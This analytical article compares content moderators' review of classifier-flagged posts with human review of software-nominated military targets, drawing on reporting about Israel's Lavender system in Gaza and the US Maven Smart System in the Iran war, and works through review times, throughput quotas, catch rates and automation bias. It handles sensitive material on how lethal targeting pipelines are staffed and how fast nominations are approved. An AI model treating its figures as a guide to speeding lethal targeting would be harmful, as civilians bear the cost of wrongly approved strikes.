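# Content moderation queues as a precedent for human review of machine-nominated targets

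## How flagged posts and machine-nominated targets reach a human reviewer

Content moderation means deciding whether posts on a social media platform break its rules, and removing or restricting those that do. On the largest platforms, software first flags posts that probably need action. People then decide many of those cases one at a time, often in less than a minute each. Thousands of people do this job, many of them for outside contractors.

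Armed forces have started to organise part of their targeting in a similar way. Software sifts drone video, satellite images, phone records and other intelligence, and proposes people, objects or places to attack. An analyst or officer is supposed to review each proposal before anyone fires. Militaries disclose little about these reviews, but researchers, journalists and platforms have documented moderators' work for years. If the two jobs are similar enough, that record gives some idea of what to expect from people who review targets. Few authors have compared the two directly, so most of the links between them are inferences, which depend first on how an item moves through each system.

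In both content moderation and targeting, a *flag* is a software output that marks an item as probably needing action. In targeting, the flag is a *nomination*, a target proposed for human review. The *review queue* is the ordered list of flagged items waiting for a human decision. A *decision-support system* is software that gives recommendations or information to a person who formally makes the decision. Armed forces usually describe their targeting software this way.

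### A post on a platform

When somebody uploads a video to Facebook that shows armed men standing over bodies, a classifier processes it first. A classifier is a program trained on past examples that scores each new item on how likely it is to break a given rule. Meta (2022), which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that its artificial intelligence teams make general models that can recognise what a photo shows or interpret text, and that its enforcement teams then build on those models.

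Flags also come from users who report posts and from software that compares new uploads with material the platform already knows. *Common Automation Models*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, gives an example of where matching falls short. A human rights group may post footage to document a war crime, and a terrorist organisation may post the same footage as propaganda. The first use may be acceptable when the second is not, but the footage alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

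Somebody chooses a threshold, and the system acts on any item that scores above it. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 10,000 posts in an hour, and 500 of them break a rule. With the threshold at 90 out of 100, the classifier flags 300 posts, 285 of which break the rule. *Precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 95%. The remaining 15 are *wrong flags*, items flagged by mistake. The classifier misses 215 other posts that break the rule.

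Now the platform lowers the threshold to 70. The same classifier, working on the same posts, flags 600 of them, 450 correctly. It misses only 50 violations, far fewer than before, but precision falls to 75% and wrong flags rise tenfold to 150. If a human reviewer checks all 600 posts and rejects 100 of the wrong flags, the reviewer's *catch rate* (the share of wrong flags that the human rejects) is two-thirds, and 50 harmless posts still come down. An accuracy figure therefore means little without its threshold, which a platform can change without new technology. Meta did so in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require "much higher confidence" before its filters took content down (quoted in Kayyali 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Other things equal, raising the threshold means fewer wrong removals and more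 violations left up.

A platform can use more than one threshold. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described software that may remove a post automatically when a violation is nearly certain, while less certain cases go to review teams. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, most removals are automatic. Human reviewers therefore receive the doubtful middle cases and the user reports that the software could not settle, but not the clearest cases.

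Suppose our video scores 75 and goes to a person. Automation first routes it to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explained, and then ranks it against everything else waiting. Meta bases the ranking on how much harm the content could do, online or offline, how quickly people are sharing it, and how likely it is to violate the rules. Meta says that before it ranked the queue this way, reviewers spent the vast majority of their time on user reports, many of them trivial or clearly unfounded.

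A reviewer then opens the video, checks it against the written rules and records a decision. The time from opening the video to recording the decision is the *handling time*. Meta uses each decision as training data for the classifier, so correcting a wrong flag makes another slightly less likely, while upholding one reinforces the error.

An auditor may later re-examine a sample of the reviewer's decisions, and the share the auditor judges correct is the reviewer's *quality score*. The person who uploaded the video can also appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the post goes back up, though perhaps too late to matter much.

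Platforms are now automating part of this human work. Citing the Financial Times, heise online wrote this year that large language models had already taken over half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company expected them to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. People keep the higher-level work, such as account appeals and referrals to law enforcement, according to the market research firm EMARKETER. Most of what is known about moderators therefore describes a shrinking queue, though it remains the best-documented case of people checking a machine's flags at volume.

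### A nomination in a targeting process

More people handle a military target than a flagged post. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of American army exercises, describes the sequence that soldiers practise. They find potential targets, identify and locate them, keep only the valid and lawful ones, rank those by priority, assign them to firing units, and fire. Analysts then examine the damage.

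Israel's military has used image-recognition software to look for buried rocket launchers, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, republished in the NZ Herald. The software compares years of satellite pictures and picks out small changes in farmland that suggest somebody has buried a launcher, and each detection serves as a nomination. Other software scores people, using information such as their phone contacts and how often they change address.

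An analyst reviews the finding next. Before the Gaza war, according to Dwoskin's sources, Israeli analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information current. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the proposed target before it could enter the "target bank", the standing list of places and people cleared for possible attack. According to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a database of thousands of potential targets and "no-strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A specialist called a weaponeer matches munitions to targets, planners assemble the results into a war plan, and the operations staff turn the plan into orders, typically for two days ahead.

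At some point in this process, staff estimate how many civilians the attack would harm, and a commander weighs that against the expected military advantage. Software now does some of the estimating too. One Israeli soldier told Dwoskin about a campaign against roughly 50 buildings in northern Gaza in which analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, divided by the number of people thought to live in the district, and treated the result as the share of residents still at home. If it was 25% or less, the system showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier pointed out that phones run out of power and that small children do not carry them. In a case like this, the commander's decision depends on two machine outputs, one about the target and one about the bystanders.

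The law behind these checks is Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. States commonly read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the treaty requires the attacker to treat them as one. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to verify part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

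The rule sets no minimum review time and no maximum error rate. It applies to people, and whether they meet it depends on what they could have done. A glance at a screen may be enough for an officer who is facing incoming fire with two minutes to decide and no other information, but probably not for one who has all afternoon and access to the raw intelligence. Most of the argument about machine nominations is about the difference between the check somebody made and the check they could have made.

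### Lavender in Gaza

*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, is the most detailed public account of a target review queue. It used six Israeli intelligence officers as sources and concerns Lavender, a program that Israel's military used in the Gaza war from October 2023.

According to these officers, Lavender rated almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military gave it data on known members, and it searched the rest of the population for the same characteristics. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at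 a lower threshold", and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began flagging police officers and civil defence workers.

The officers put the error rate at roughly 10%, based on a check of several hundred randomly sampled names. Some wrong flags came from a shared name or nickname. Others occurred because a man marked by Lavender had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the system tracked the phone. In the terms used for platforms, the reported precision was about 90%. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been wrongly flagged. This estimate is not in the magazine's report, and it is shaky because nobody has published the threshold the army used when it drew its sample. If that threshold was stricter than the one that produced the 37,000 names, the number of wrong flags would be higher.

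What happened between the rating and the bombing is disputed. B. described spending "20 seconds" on each target and doing dozens a day. The check was to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list must be a mistake. An examination of expected civilian harm still followed. B. judged that the human reviewer added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Because the check only establishes whether the target is a man, it cannot catch a wrongly flagged man, however much time or care the officer takes.

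The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the account. It told the Guardian that it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

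Some of this is hard to reconcile with other evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of the army intelligence unit's data science centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, then ranks the results against a threshold. Three people familiar with the systems told Dwoskin that Lavender scores individuals on their likelihood of being a member. The two accounts of the review itself could both be accurate, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. The IDF gave no handling times in its reply. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis that compared the newspapers' account with the military's, noted that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

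Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) have since challenged the "20 seconds" figure in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, their study of how far West Point cadets defer to an algorithm's advice when identifying targets. They wrote that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect". In their reading, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. They cite Dwoskin's investigation for this.

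Dwoskin's reporting only partly supports them. Dwoskin reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel (a related program that nominates buildings and other sites), and even three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. But Dwoskin also found that at the start of the war the army went from requiring two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction to requiring one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration needed was that the target was male, which is the same check B. described. The explanation from rules of engagement is also compatible with a 20-second review. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that nobody asked them to look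 harder because their superiors had accepted a margin of error.

Practice probably varied by unit, by week and by the target's rank. One officer told the magazine that a senior commander justified an analyst's time but a junior militant did not. Another claimed that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, although a third said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems some weeks into the war. The "20 seconds" figure is one officer's recollection of handling low-ranking targets, and nobody outside the military has measured an average. Fortune (2024) noted that the magazine named none of its sources, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, observed that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

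A calculation not found in these accounts shows how much the disputed review times would affect the workload. At 20 seconds each, a list of 37,000 people takes about 206 hours to review. Dwoskin's sources put the staff of the "target factory" at about 300 soldiers early in the war. If they split the list evenly, each soldier would need 41 minutes. At three minutes per name, each would need a little over six hours, and at five hours per name, more than 600 hours, or several months of ordinary working days. So even at the lower end of the range that Kahn and colleagues rely on, a staff of that size could approve the whole list in a day. Only the upper end looks like the slow cross-checking that Israeli officers described from earlier wars.

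Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that is right, reviewing the same data for longer would not always help.

### Maven in the Iran war

In the American system, by contrast, the workflow is public and officials talk about it with some pride, but there is almost no information on how individual reviews go.

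Project Maven began at the Pentagon in 2017 as an attempt to use software to analyze drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, grew out of it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the steps. Computer-vision models scan satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. An analyst reviews and validates the label. The user can then select the target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons within reach, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the effect on the same screen. Probasco adds that the software sends the request up the chain of command for approval, a step that demonstration videos tend to omit.

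The gains in speed are large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the best American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, where the original had more than 2,000. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped for firing units that could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If a cell of 20 did that, with every member deciding targets and nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds. (That division is not Probasco's, and the army has not said how many people would share the work.)

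The war that the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS called a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. By 6 April, day 38, they had struck over 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), or about 340 a day on average.

Reviewers did not face 13,000 new nominations during the war, because the first day's strikes worked through a target list that Central Command had kept for years, as CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* noted. People had presumably examined much of that list long before the war. Entries can go out of date, though, and the strike on a school in Minab that first day raises this question among others. Reviewers are under more pressure with targets that turn up during the fighting. General Dan Caine,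 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted more than 4,000 of these "dynamic" targets, LatestLY reported, or about 105 a day. Nobody has said publicly how many nominations reviewers turned down, and we can't work that out from the total number of targets struck.

Officials' descriptions focus on time. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee in May, in *Written Statement for the Record*, that Maven and a companion data platform had helped compress targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's area had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures evidently cover different parts of the process, and neither is a handling time. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, made a similar claim about hours and days becoming seconds,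 and insisted that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both claims may be true. A process can shrink to seconds because software now fetches the satellite image that an analyst once had to request by email, or because the analyst spends less time looking at it.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The claim has some support. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that before such tools analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Less gathering could leave far more time for judgment, but commanders can instead use that time to pursue more targets, and a tenfold rise in first-day strikes suggests that a good part of it went to that. CSIS's claim can't be checked against Maven's precision in the Iran war, because no figure is public.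 Stanley offered none, and the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to discuss the system's performance with Al-Monitor (2026). Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, writing for The Washington Institute in November, considered the speed a real advantage but warned that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

### Where the two processes part

The table below compares the stages. The military column describes the process as armed forces set it out, but the Lavender accounts show that practice can differ from it.

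| Stage | A post on a platform | A nomination in a targeting process |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classifier score, match with known material, or user report | Object detected in imagery, or score given to a person |
| Action with no human review | Yes, for near-certain violations | None, officially |
| Order of review | Severity, spread, likelihood of violation | Military priority, chance to strike |
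| First human check | A reviewer, who usually decides the case | An analyst, who passes it on |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | No routine equivalent | Lawyer, no-strike list, estimate of civilian harm |
| Senior approval | Only for escalated cases | Commander |
| Action | Removal or restriction | Strike |
| Afterwards | Sample audit, appeal, retraining of the classifier | Damage assessment |

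Targeting has no official counterpart to automatic removal, so a target reviewer gets the clear cases that software would handle before a moderator saw them, as well as the doubtful ones. If the software is accurate, the reviewer sees a long run of correct nominations with an occasional wrong one, and has to stay suspicious throughout. In the Lavender accounts, people with high scores still went to a human reviewer, who had very little to do, whereas a post with a similarly high score would have skipped human review.

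Targeting has the extra layers of review before the decision, and in theory they are a large safeguard. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each examine the evidence afresh and catch half of the wrong flags that reach them, 12 or 13 out of 100 wrong flags get through. If the lawyer and the commander accept the analyst's identification of the target and examine only the legal and military questions, 50 get through, even though the same three people sign off. Dwoskin's sources gave some reason to worry about the second case. Israel's senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation had come from an algorithm or a human source, and one former official doubted that the person preparing the report always knew.

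Platforms have more ways than militaries to discover a mistake after the decision. Auditors re-open a sample of cases and users appeal, and either can show that a flag was wrong in time to restore the post and correct the classifier. A person on a target list does not know about the nomination and cannot contest it. Damage assessment, the last step in the military sequence, mainly determines whether the weapon destroyed what it was aimed at. Finding out whether the software was right about who the person was requires a separate inquiry, which someone has to decide to open.

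## Seconds per decision under throughput targets

A *throughput target* is a required or expected number of decisions per hour or shift. It limits the average handling time. For example, a reviewer who has to get through 1,500 items in eight hours can spend only about 19 seconds on each. Facebook has denied setting such targets, but moderators working for its contractors, and for TikTok or TikTok's contractors, describe them in detail.

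### How long moderators get

Most of the figures come from moderators, who are often anonymous because they have signed non-disclosure agreements. Chris Gray, who reviewed Facebook posts at night in Dublin and later took the company to court, gave his figures in TechRadar's *Can Facebook ever be kept safe without hurting staff?* (around 2019), which also covers a documentary about reviewers in the Philippines. For *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, Perrigo (2022) interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees of Sama, a Facebook contractor in Nairobi, and read some of their performance reviews. Nine moderators in Colombia spoke to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism for *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022). Eleven TikTok workers in London spoke to Gebrekidan (2026) for *Unveiling*, before TikTok's layoffs of August 2025.

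For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India. Chatterjee reported their workload in the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). The figure for Ghana comes from *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* (2025) by Foxglove, a legal campaign group that was preparing a case against Meta at the time.

| Place | Platform | Reported | Output | Time per item |
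|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Facebook | About 2019 | Not given | 8 to 10 seconds |
| Dublin | Facebook | About 2019 | 500 to 600 items a night | 30 seconds |
| Bogotá | TikTok | 2022 | 900 to 1,000 videos a day | About 15 seconds |
| Nairobi | Facebook | 2022 | Nearly 580 items a day | 50 seconds on average |
| India | Several | 2025 | About 1,500 items in eight hours | 15 to 20 seconds |
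| Accra | Facebook | 2025 | Not given | Sometimes 20 seconds |
| London | TikTok | 2026 | 172 videos an hour | About 21 seconds (worked out from the hourly target) |

The times in the last column do not all measure the same thing. Álvaro, one of the moderators in Bogotá, had about 15 seconds to view each of 900 videos. But his shift, excluding breaks, was seven hours, or 28 seconds per video, so the 15 seconds probably covers only the viewing and not the whole decision. When he once reviewed only 700 videos, at 36 seconds each, he received a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance". In Dublin, 600 items at 30 seconds each would fill only five hours of an eight-hour night, so Gray's 30 seconds was probably a limit on any single item, and his average time between decisions was longer.

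People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter, a union or a lawyer, so the worst workplaces may be over-represented. *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025) draws on conversations with about 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. Many thought their targets were attainable, while others found them unsustainable.

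*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) timed 25 experienced Snapchat moderators directly instead of relying on anyone's memory. From when a post appeared on screen to when the moderator moved on to the next, the average was 18.14 seconds. The posts were English text, and the moderators knew that the researchers were timing them, but the result makes the accounts from India and London easier to believe.

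### Quotas and less formal pressure

In *Who Reviews Objectionable Content on Facebook* (July 2018), Ellen Silver, Facebook's vice president of operations, called it a misconception that quotas drove the company's reviewers. They "aren't required to evaluate any set number of posts", Silver wrote. Facebook gave general guidelines on how long each type of content might take, so that it would have enough staff, but encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

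Perrigo found a stricter system in Nairobi, where Sama timed moderators from when they opened an item and compared each person's average with 50 seconds every week. Anyone who stayed too slow went into a retraining programme, and a moderator whom Perrigo calls Idris believed he could eventually lose his job. Other moderators in Kenya described the same 50 seconds in accounts Zeale summarised this year. Meta's spokesperson told Perrigo that the company asks contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they need. Idris blamed Sama's managers for the pressure, not Facebook, though he said their excuse was always that the client had noticed his handling time.

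Silver's denial and the Nairobi target may both be accurate. Suppose a company assumes that each item takes 50 seconds and hires just enough people to clear the queue at that speed. If reviewers take 70 seconds instead, about 29% of the day's items are still waiting at the end of the day, and managers will want to know why. A staffing estimate can therefore become a target without anybody at head office setting a quota. Sama's employees told Perrigo that their target moved between 36 and 70 seconds depending on workload and staffing. That fits this explanation, since posts presumably don't become much easier to judge when the workload rises.

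A formal quota is a set number with a penalty for missing it. Managers can also speed people up without one:

- **Pay.** In Bogotá a monthly bonus for speed, punctuality and accuracy was worth up to a quarter of salary. Some moderators interviewed for UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, a 2025 report that also surveyed 206 moderators, said that productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay.
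- **Rankings.** One of Gebrekidan's interviewees in London said that a colleague who did just 0.2% better might get a bonus when you did not.
- **Accuracy scores.** The same London workers risked a performance plan, which could end in dismissal, if they scored below 90% three times in a row. A score like this should slow people down, but they had to reach it while also meeting the hourly target.
- **A visible backlog.** *QUEST* (2021), a paper on the software Facebook uses to simulate its review queues, describes an upper limit on how long the system may take to review a job. A moderator in Portugal told UNI Global Union that the evening shift had more content and fewer people than the morning one, and that managers answered complaints by saying they put the good workers on evenings.

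In 2025, TikTok advertised for a *Performance Analyst* to track moderation teams' average handle time, accuracy and task volume, and to produce scorecards that guide performance incentives. The advertisement gives no target figures.

The pace has risen in at least some places. A moderator in Tunisia told UNI Global Union that daily video targets had more than doubled within a year, and that people watched at double or triple speed to keep up. Automation doesn't necessarily relieve the people who remain. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees described "skeleton teams" with two-thirds or half of their former staff.

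### What speed does to accuracy

Extra time lets a reviewer gather more evidence, but how much it helps depends on the item. Nudity is usually obvious at once. Whether a slur is abuse or a joke between friends may depend on the comments underneath, and a video may break the rules only in its last minute. A 30-second limit therefore does little harm on easy posts but a lot on posts where the evidence takes time to find.

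Perrigo saw Facebook guidance that told moderators to watch only the first 15 seconds of a long video before approving it, provided that the title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and neither users nor software had flagged a particular moment. Meta said the guidance was meant to avoid wasted time on long videos that didn't appear to break any rules. Perrigo suggested that the guidance might explain why some hate speech stayed up in Ethiopia. In one two-hour video, a man speaking Amharic called in coded terms for ethnic cleansing. The video stayed up for at least three months after a rights group said it had reported it.

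Hurried reviewers also tend to choose the decision that takes the least work. On some of the platforms Chatterjee studied, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, and moderators were more likely to remove it. One moderator, quoted in NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*, "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time". Others left complex cases in the queue and chose ones they could settle quickly.

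The same could happen in targeting. If an analyst can approve a nomination with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, time pressure will produce more approvals, even if nobody has ordered them. If approval requires the paragraph instead, time pressure will produce more rejections. No public account of Lavender or Maven gives the number of steps for each choice, though anyone with access to the software could easily count them.

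Time pressure may also make people rely more on the software. Chatterjee found that moderators used automated tools to remove flagged words because an independent assessment took longer. The laboratory evidence is weaker. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), time pressure only marginally increased over-reliance among participants who saw the AI's advice after making their own judgement. Participants under time pressure were significantly faster when they saw the advice first, and content moderators and target reviewers normally see the flag first.

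### Explanations that save time

Software can sometimes make reviewers quicker without making them less accurate. In the Snapchat experiment, each moderator judged 2,400 posts in three blocks of 800. In one block they saw only the post. In another they also saw a general description of the rule it had supposedly broken. In the third, tags marked the words that made it a violation, such as the group under attack and the insult. A tenth of the posts were harmless, and another tenth broke the rules but came with a wrong explanation.

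The general description had no effect on speed, and 80% of the moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on the harmless posts and those with wrong explanations. But people had prepared and corrected these explanations, because the best model available to Calabrese and colleagues was wrong too often. The saving was also small compared with the differences between moderators, whose average times with no explanation ranged from 6.58 to 45.03 seconds.

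At the speeds in this experiment, saving 1.34 seconds per post would let a moderator review about 127 more posts in an eight-hour shift. The employer could choose to leave that time for difficult cases or raise the target.

Maven's yellow box shows an analyst where to look but not which features of the object led to its label. Marking those features might save an analyst a second or two as well. The evidence also has to be legible. In *HateBuffer* (2025), softening the wording of hateful posts to protect reviewers slowed them down, partly because they had to work out what the writer had originally meant. An analyst looking at a blurred image has a similar problem.

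### Decisions late in a shift

There is little evidence on how well moderators decide towards the end of a shift, and most of it comes from people doing other work. According to *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), research on fatigue links repeating a task for a long time to slower reactions and poorer decisions, and the US Air Force found that airmen's cognitive performance kept falling during long mandatory shifts. The paper's subjects did small paid tasks online, and the quality of their work stayed consistent throughout, but they could stop whenever they were tired, which a moderator with a quota can't do.

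*Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (2016) suggests the opposite. In sessions of ten comments, the average score from other users fell by about 0.3 points with each comment after the first. The cause could be boredom rather than fatigue, and writing comments is a different task from checking them against rules.

In *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, 2022), more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts, and those who had done the work longest had the strongest negative experience. This finding relates time in the job to how moderators felt, and doesn't show whether they made more mistakes late in a shift. *HateBuffer* cites a standard recommendation of a 7.5-minute break after every 50 minutes of review, but the recommendation alone doesn't show how fast accuracy falls without a break.

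It is reasonable to expect reviewers' accuracy to decline somewhat over a long shift, but without published figures there is no good basis for saying how much. Platforms could probably measure the decline from their own records, since they time decisions and audit a sample every week. An army could do the same with its target reviews.

### 72 seconds or 70 minutes

The time available for each nomination depends on four quantities:

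time per review = (reviewers × working time of each) ÷ (nominations × reviews per nomination)

If a cell of 20 people split the army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds, as calculated earlier from Probasco's figures. That is longer than the 50 seconds a Nairobi moderator gets and over three times the 21 seconds a London moderator gets.

The time available per target depends heavily on the assumptions. If two people have to check every target, each has 36 seconds. If only five of the 20 people review targets while the rest handle weapons, communications and damage assessment, each reviewer has 18 seconds. If the goal is for ten such cells combined, the time rises to 12 minutes. If half of the 1,000 nominations pass review and one commander has to approve them all, the commander has 7.2 seconds for each.

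The pace appears much slower in the Iran war, which had 13,000 strikes, or about 342 a day. If 50 reviewers worked eight-hour shifts and split each day's targets evenly, each target would get about 70 minutes of review. The figure of 50 is illustrative, because the military has not published the number of reviewers. The calculation also assumes they rejected no targets. The next table varies both assumptions.

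| Reviewers per day | 1 nomination per target struck | 10 nominations per target struck | 100 nominations per target struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 84 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 50 | 70 minutes | 7 minutes | 42 seconds |
| 200 | 4 hours 40 minutes | 28 minutes | 2 minutes 48 seconds |

The same 13,000 strikes could have followed reviews as short as a Filipino moderator's or reviews that each took most of a working day. The time per review depends as much on the number of rejections as on the number of staff, since rejected nominations also take time to review. Reviewers who reject many nominations may be strict, but they have less time for each one, while those who reject few have more time but may be approving almost everything.

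The time spent per decision also depends on what counts as a nomination. If every yellow box on a satellite image counts, an analyst could dismiss a hundred for each target that goes forward, at a speed much like content moderation. An officer at a later stage might see only the targets that went forward, each in a prepared file, and spend an hour on each. Claims that reviewers "had seconds" and that they "had an hour" could then both be right about different people, so such a claim is of little use unless we know which stage it describes.

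Daily averages also hide the busy hours. With 50 reviewers in three shifts, about 17 are on duty at a time. If a third of the day's 342 nominations came in during one hour and had to be decided within it, each nomination would get about nine minutes of review instead of 70. Reviewers can't use spare time in the morning on nominations that arrive in the afternoon, and they have little room to delay a decision when the target is a launcher that may drive away.

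The army's 1,000 decisions an hour is a goal for units, not a quota for individual soldiers, but the Nairobi case gives some reason to expect that it will become one. Once a commander has staffed a cell on the assumption that 20 people can handle 1,000 nominations an hour, anyone who spends five minutes on one nomination leaves more work for the others.

### Which checks would fit

The table below lists checks from the Israeli and American procedures described earlier, with rough estimates of how much of each check a single reviewer could complete. The estimates are inferred from what the checks involve, not from measured times.

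| Check | 20 seconds | 72 seconds | One hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image match the label? | Yes, if the object is distinctive | Yes, with a second image | Yes, with older images and video |
| Is the information current? | Read the date | Read the date of each source | Look for something newer |
| Does a second, independent source agree? | No | Read a summary that someone has attached | Search for one and examine it |
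| Is the site on a no-strike list? | Only if software has checked | Only if software has checked | Yes, and look for protected sites missing from the list |
| Is it a lawful military target? | Accept an earlier judgement | Clear cases, such as a tank | Most cases, with a lawyer |
| How many civilians would the attack harm? | Read a number | Read the number and its main assumption | Question the assumption or redo a simple estimate |
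| Is that harm excessive for the expected advantage? | No real weighing | Only obvious cases | Yes, for most targets |

An ordinary reader can read perhaps 240 words a minute, or a little under 300 words in 72 seconds and about 80 in 20 seconds. A reviewer with so little time therefore depends heavily on whoever wrote the summary. If that person took care and included the evidence against the nomination, 72 seconds could be enough to decide sensibly about a tank in open country. It would hardly ever be enough to establish that a particular man belongs to an armed group, because the reviewer would have to look at the phone records or messages behind the summary, and perhaps ask who was using the phone.

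Some checks take more than an hour. Finding out who lives in a building may take several days of observation, and a doubtful image may need another drone flight. In those cases the reviewer should wait. But the army's goal counts only targets chosen or dismissed, so a cell that measured itself this way would record a request for another flight as lost time.

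## How often reviewers reject a wrong flag

The catch rate, the share of wrong flags that a reviewer rejects, directly measures how often review stops errors. The time available for review is only an indirect measure, because a reviewer with an hour can still approve a wrong nomination and one with 20 seconds can sometimes reject it.

How many mistakes get through also depends on the software's precision and on how many good flags the reviewers throw out. Let *p* be the precision, *c* the catch rate, and *r* the share of correct flags that reviewers wrongly reject. Then:

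share of approved items that are wrong = (1 − p)(1 − c) / [(1 − p)(1 − c) + p(1 − r)]

The share of approved items that are wrong is the number of wrong flags reviewers approve divided by the total number of flags they approve. Suppose software with a precision of 0.9 produces 1,000 flags, 900 correct and 100 wrong. If reviewers approve everything, 10% of the approved items are wrong. If they reject half of the wrong flags (c = 0.5) and 5% of the correct ones (r = 0.05), they reject 50 wrong flags and 45 correct ones. That leaves 905 approved items, of which 50, or about 5.5%, are wrong.

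These reviewers rejected 95 flags. A different team could reject 95 at random, about 10 of them wrong and 85 correct, and 10% of the flags it approved would still be wrong. Review lowers the error rate only when c is higher than r. An army therefore can't show that its reviews work just by announcing how many nominations its reviewers reject.

The next table gives the share of approved items that are wrong, with r held at 5%.

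| Precision | Catch rate 10% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24% | 14.9% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Good reviewers can make up for mediocre software. If 75% of flags are correct and reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones, fewer wrong flags get through than if 90% are correct and reviewers catch 50%. But the share they catch probably changes with the software's precision.

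### Justified trust, automation bias and rubber-stamping

A reviewer who rejects few wrong flags isn't necessarily careless. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, so whether a reviewer has it depends on the machine's accuracy. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy dropped to 30% in snow. An analyst who trusted that version over their own judgment was relying on it too much. If a later version were right 95% of the time and the analyst still 84%, deferring to it would usually be sensible, even though the analyst would then approve most of its mistakes.

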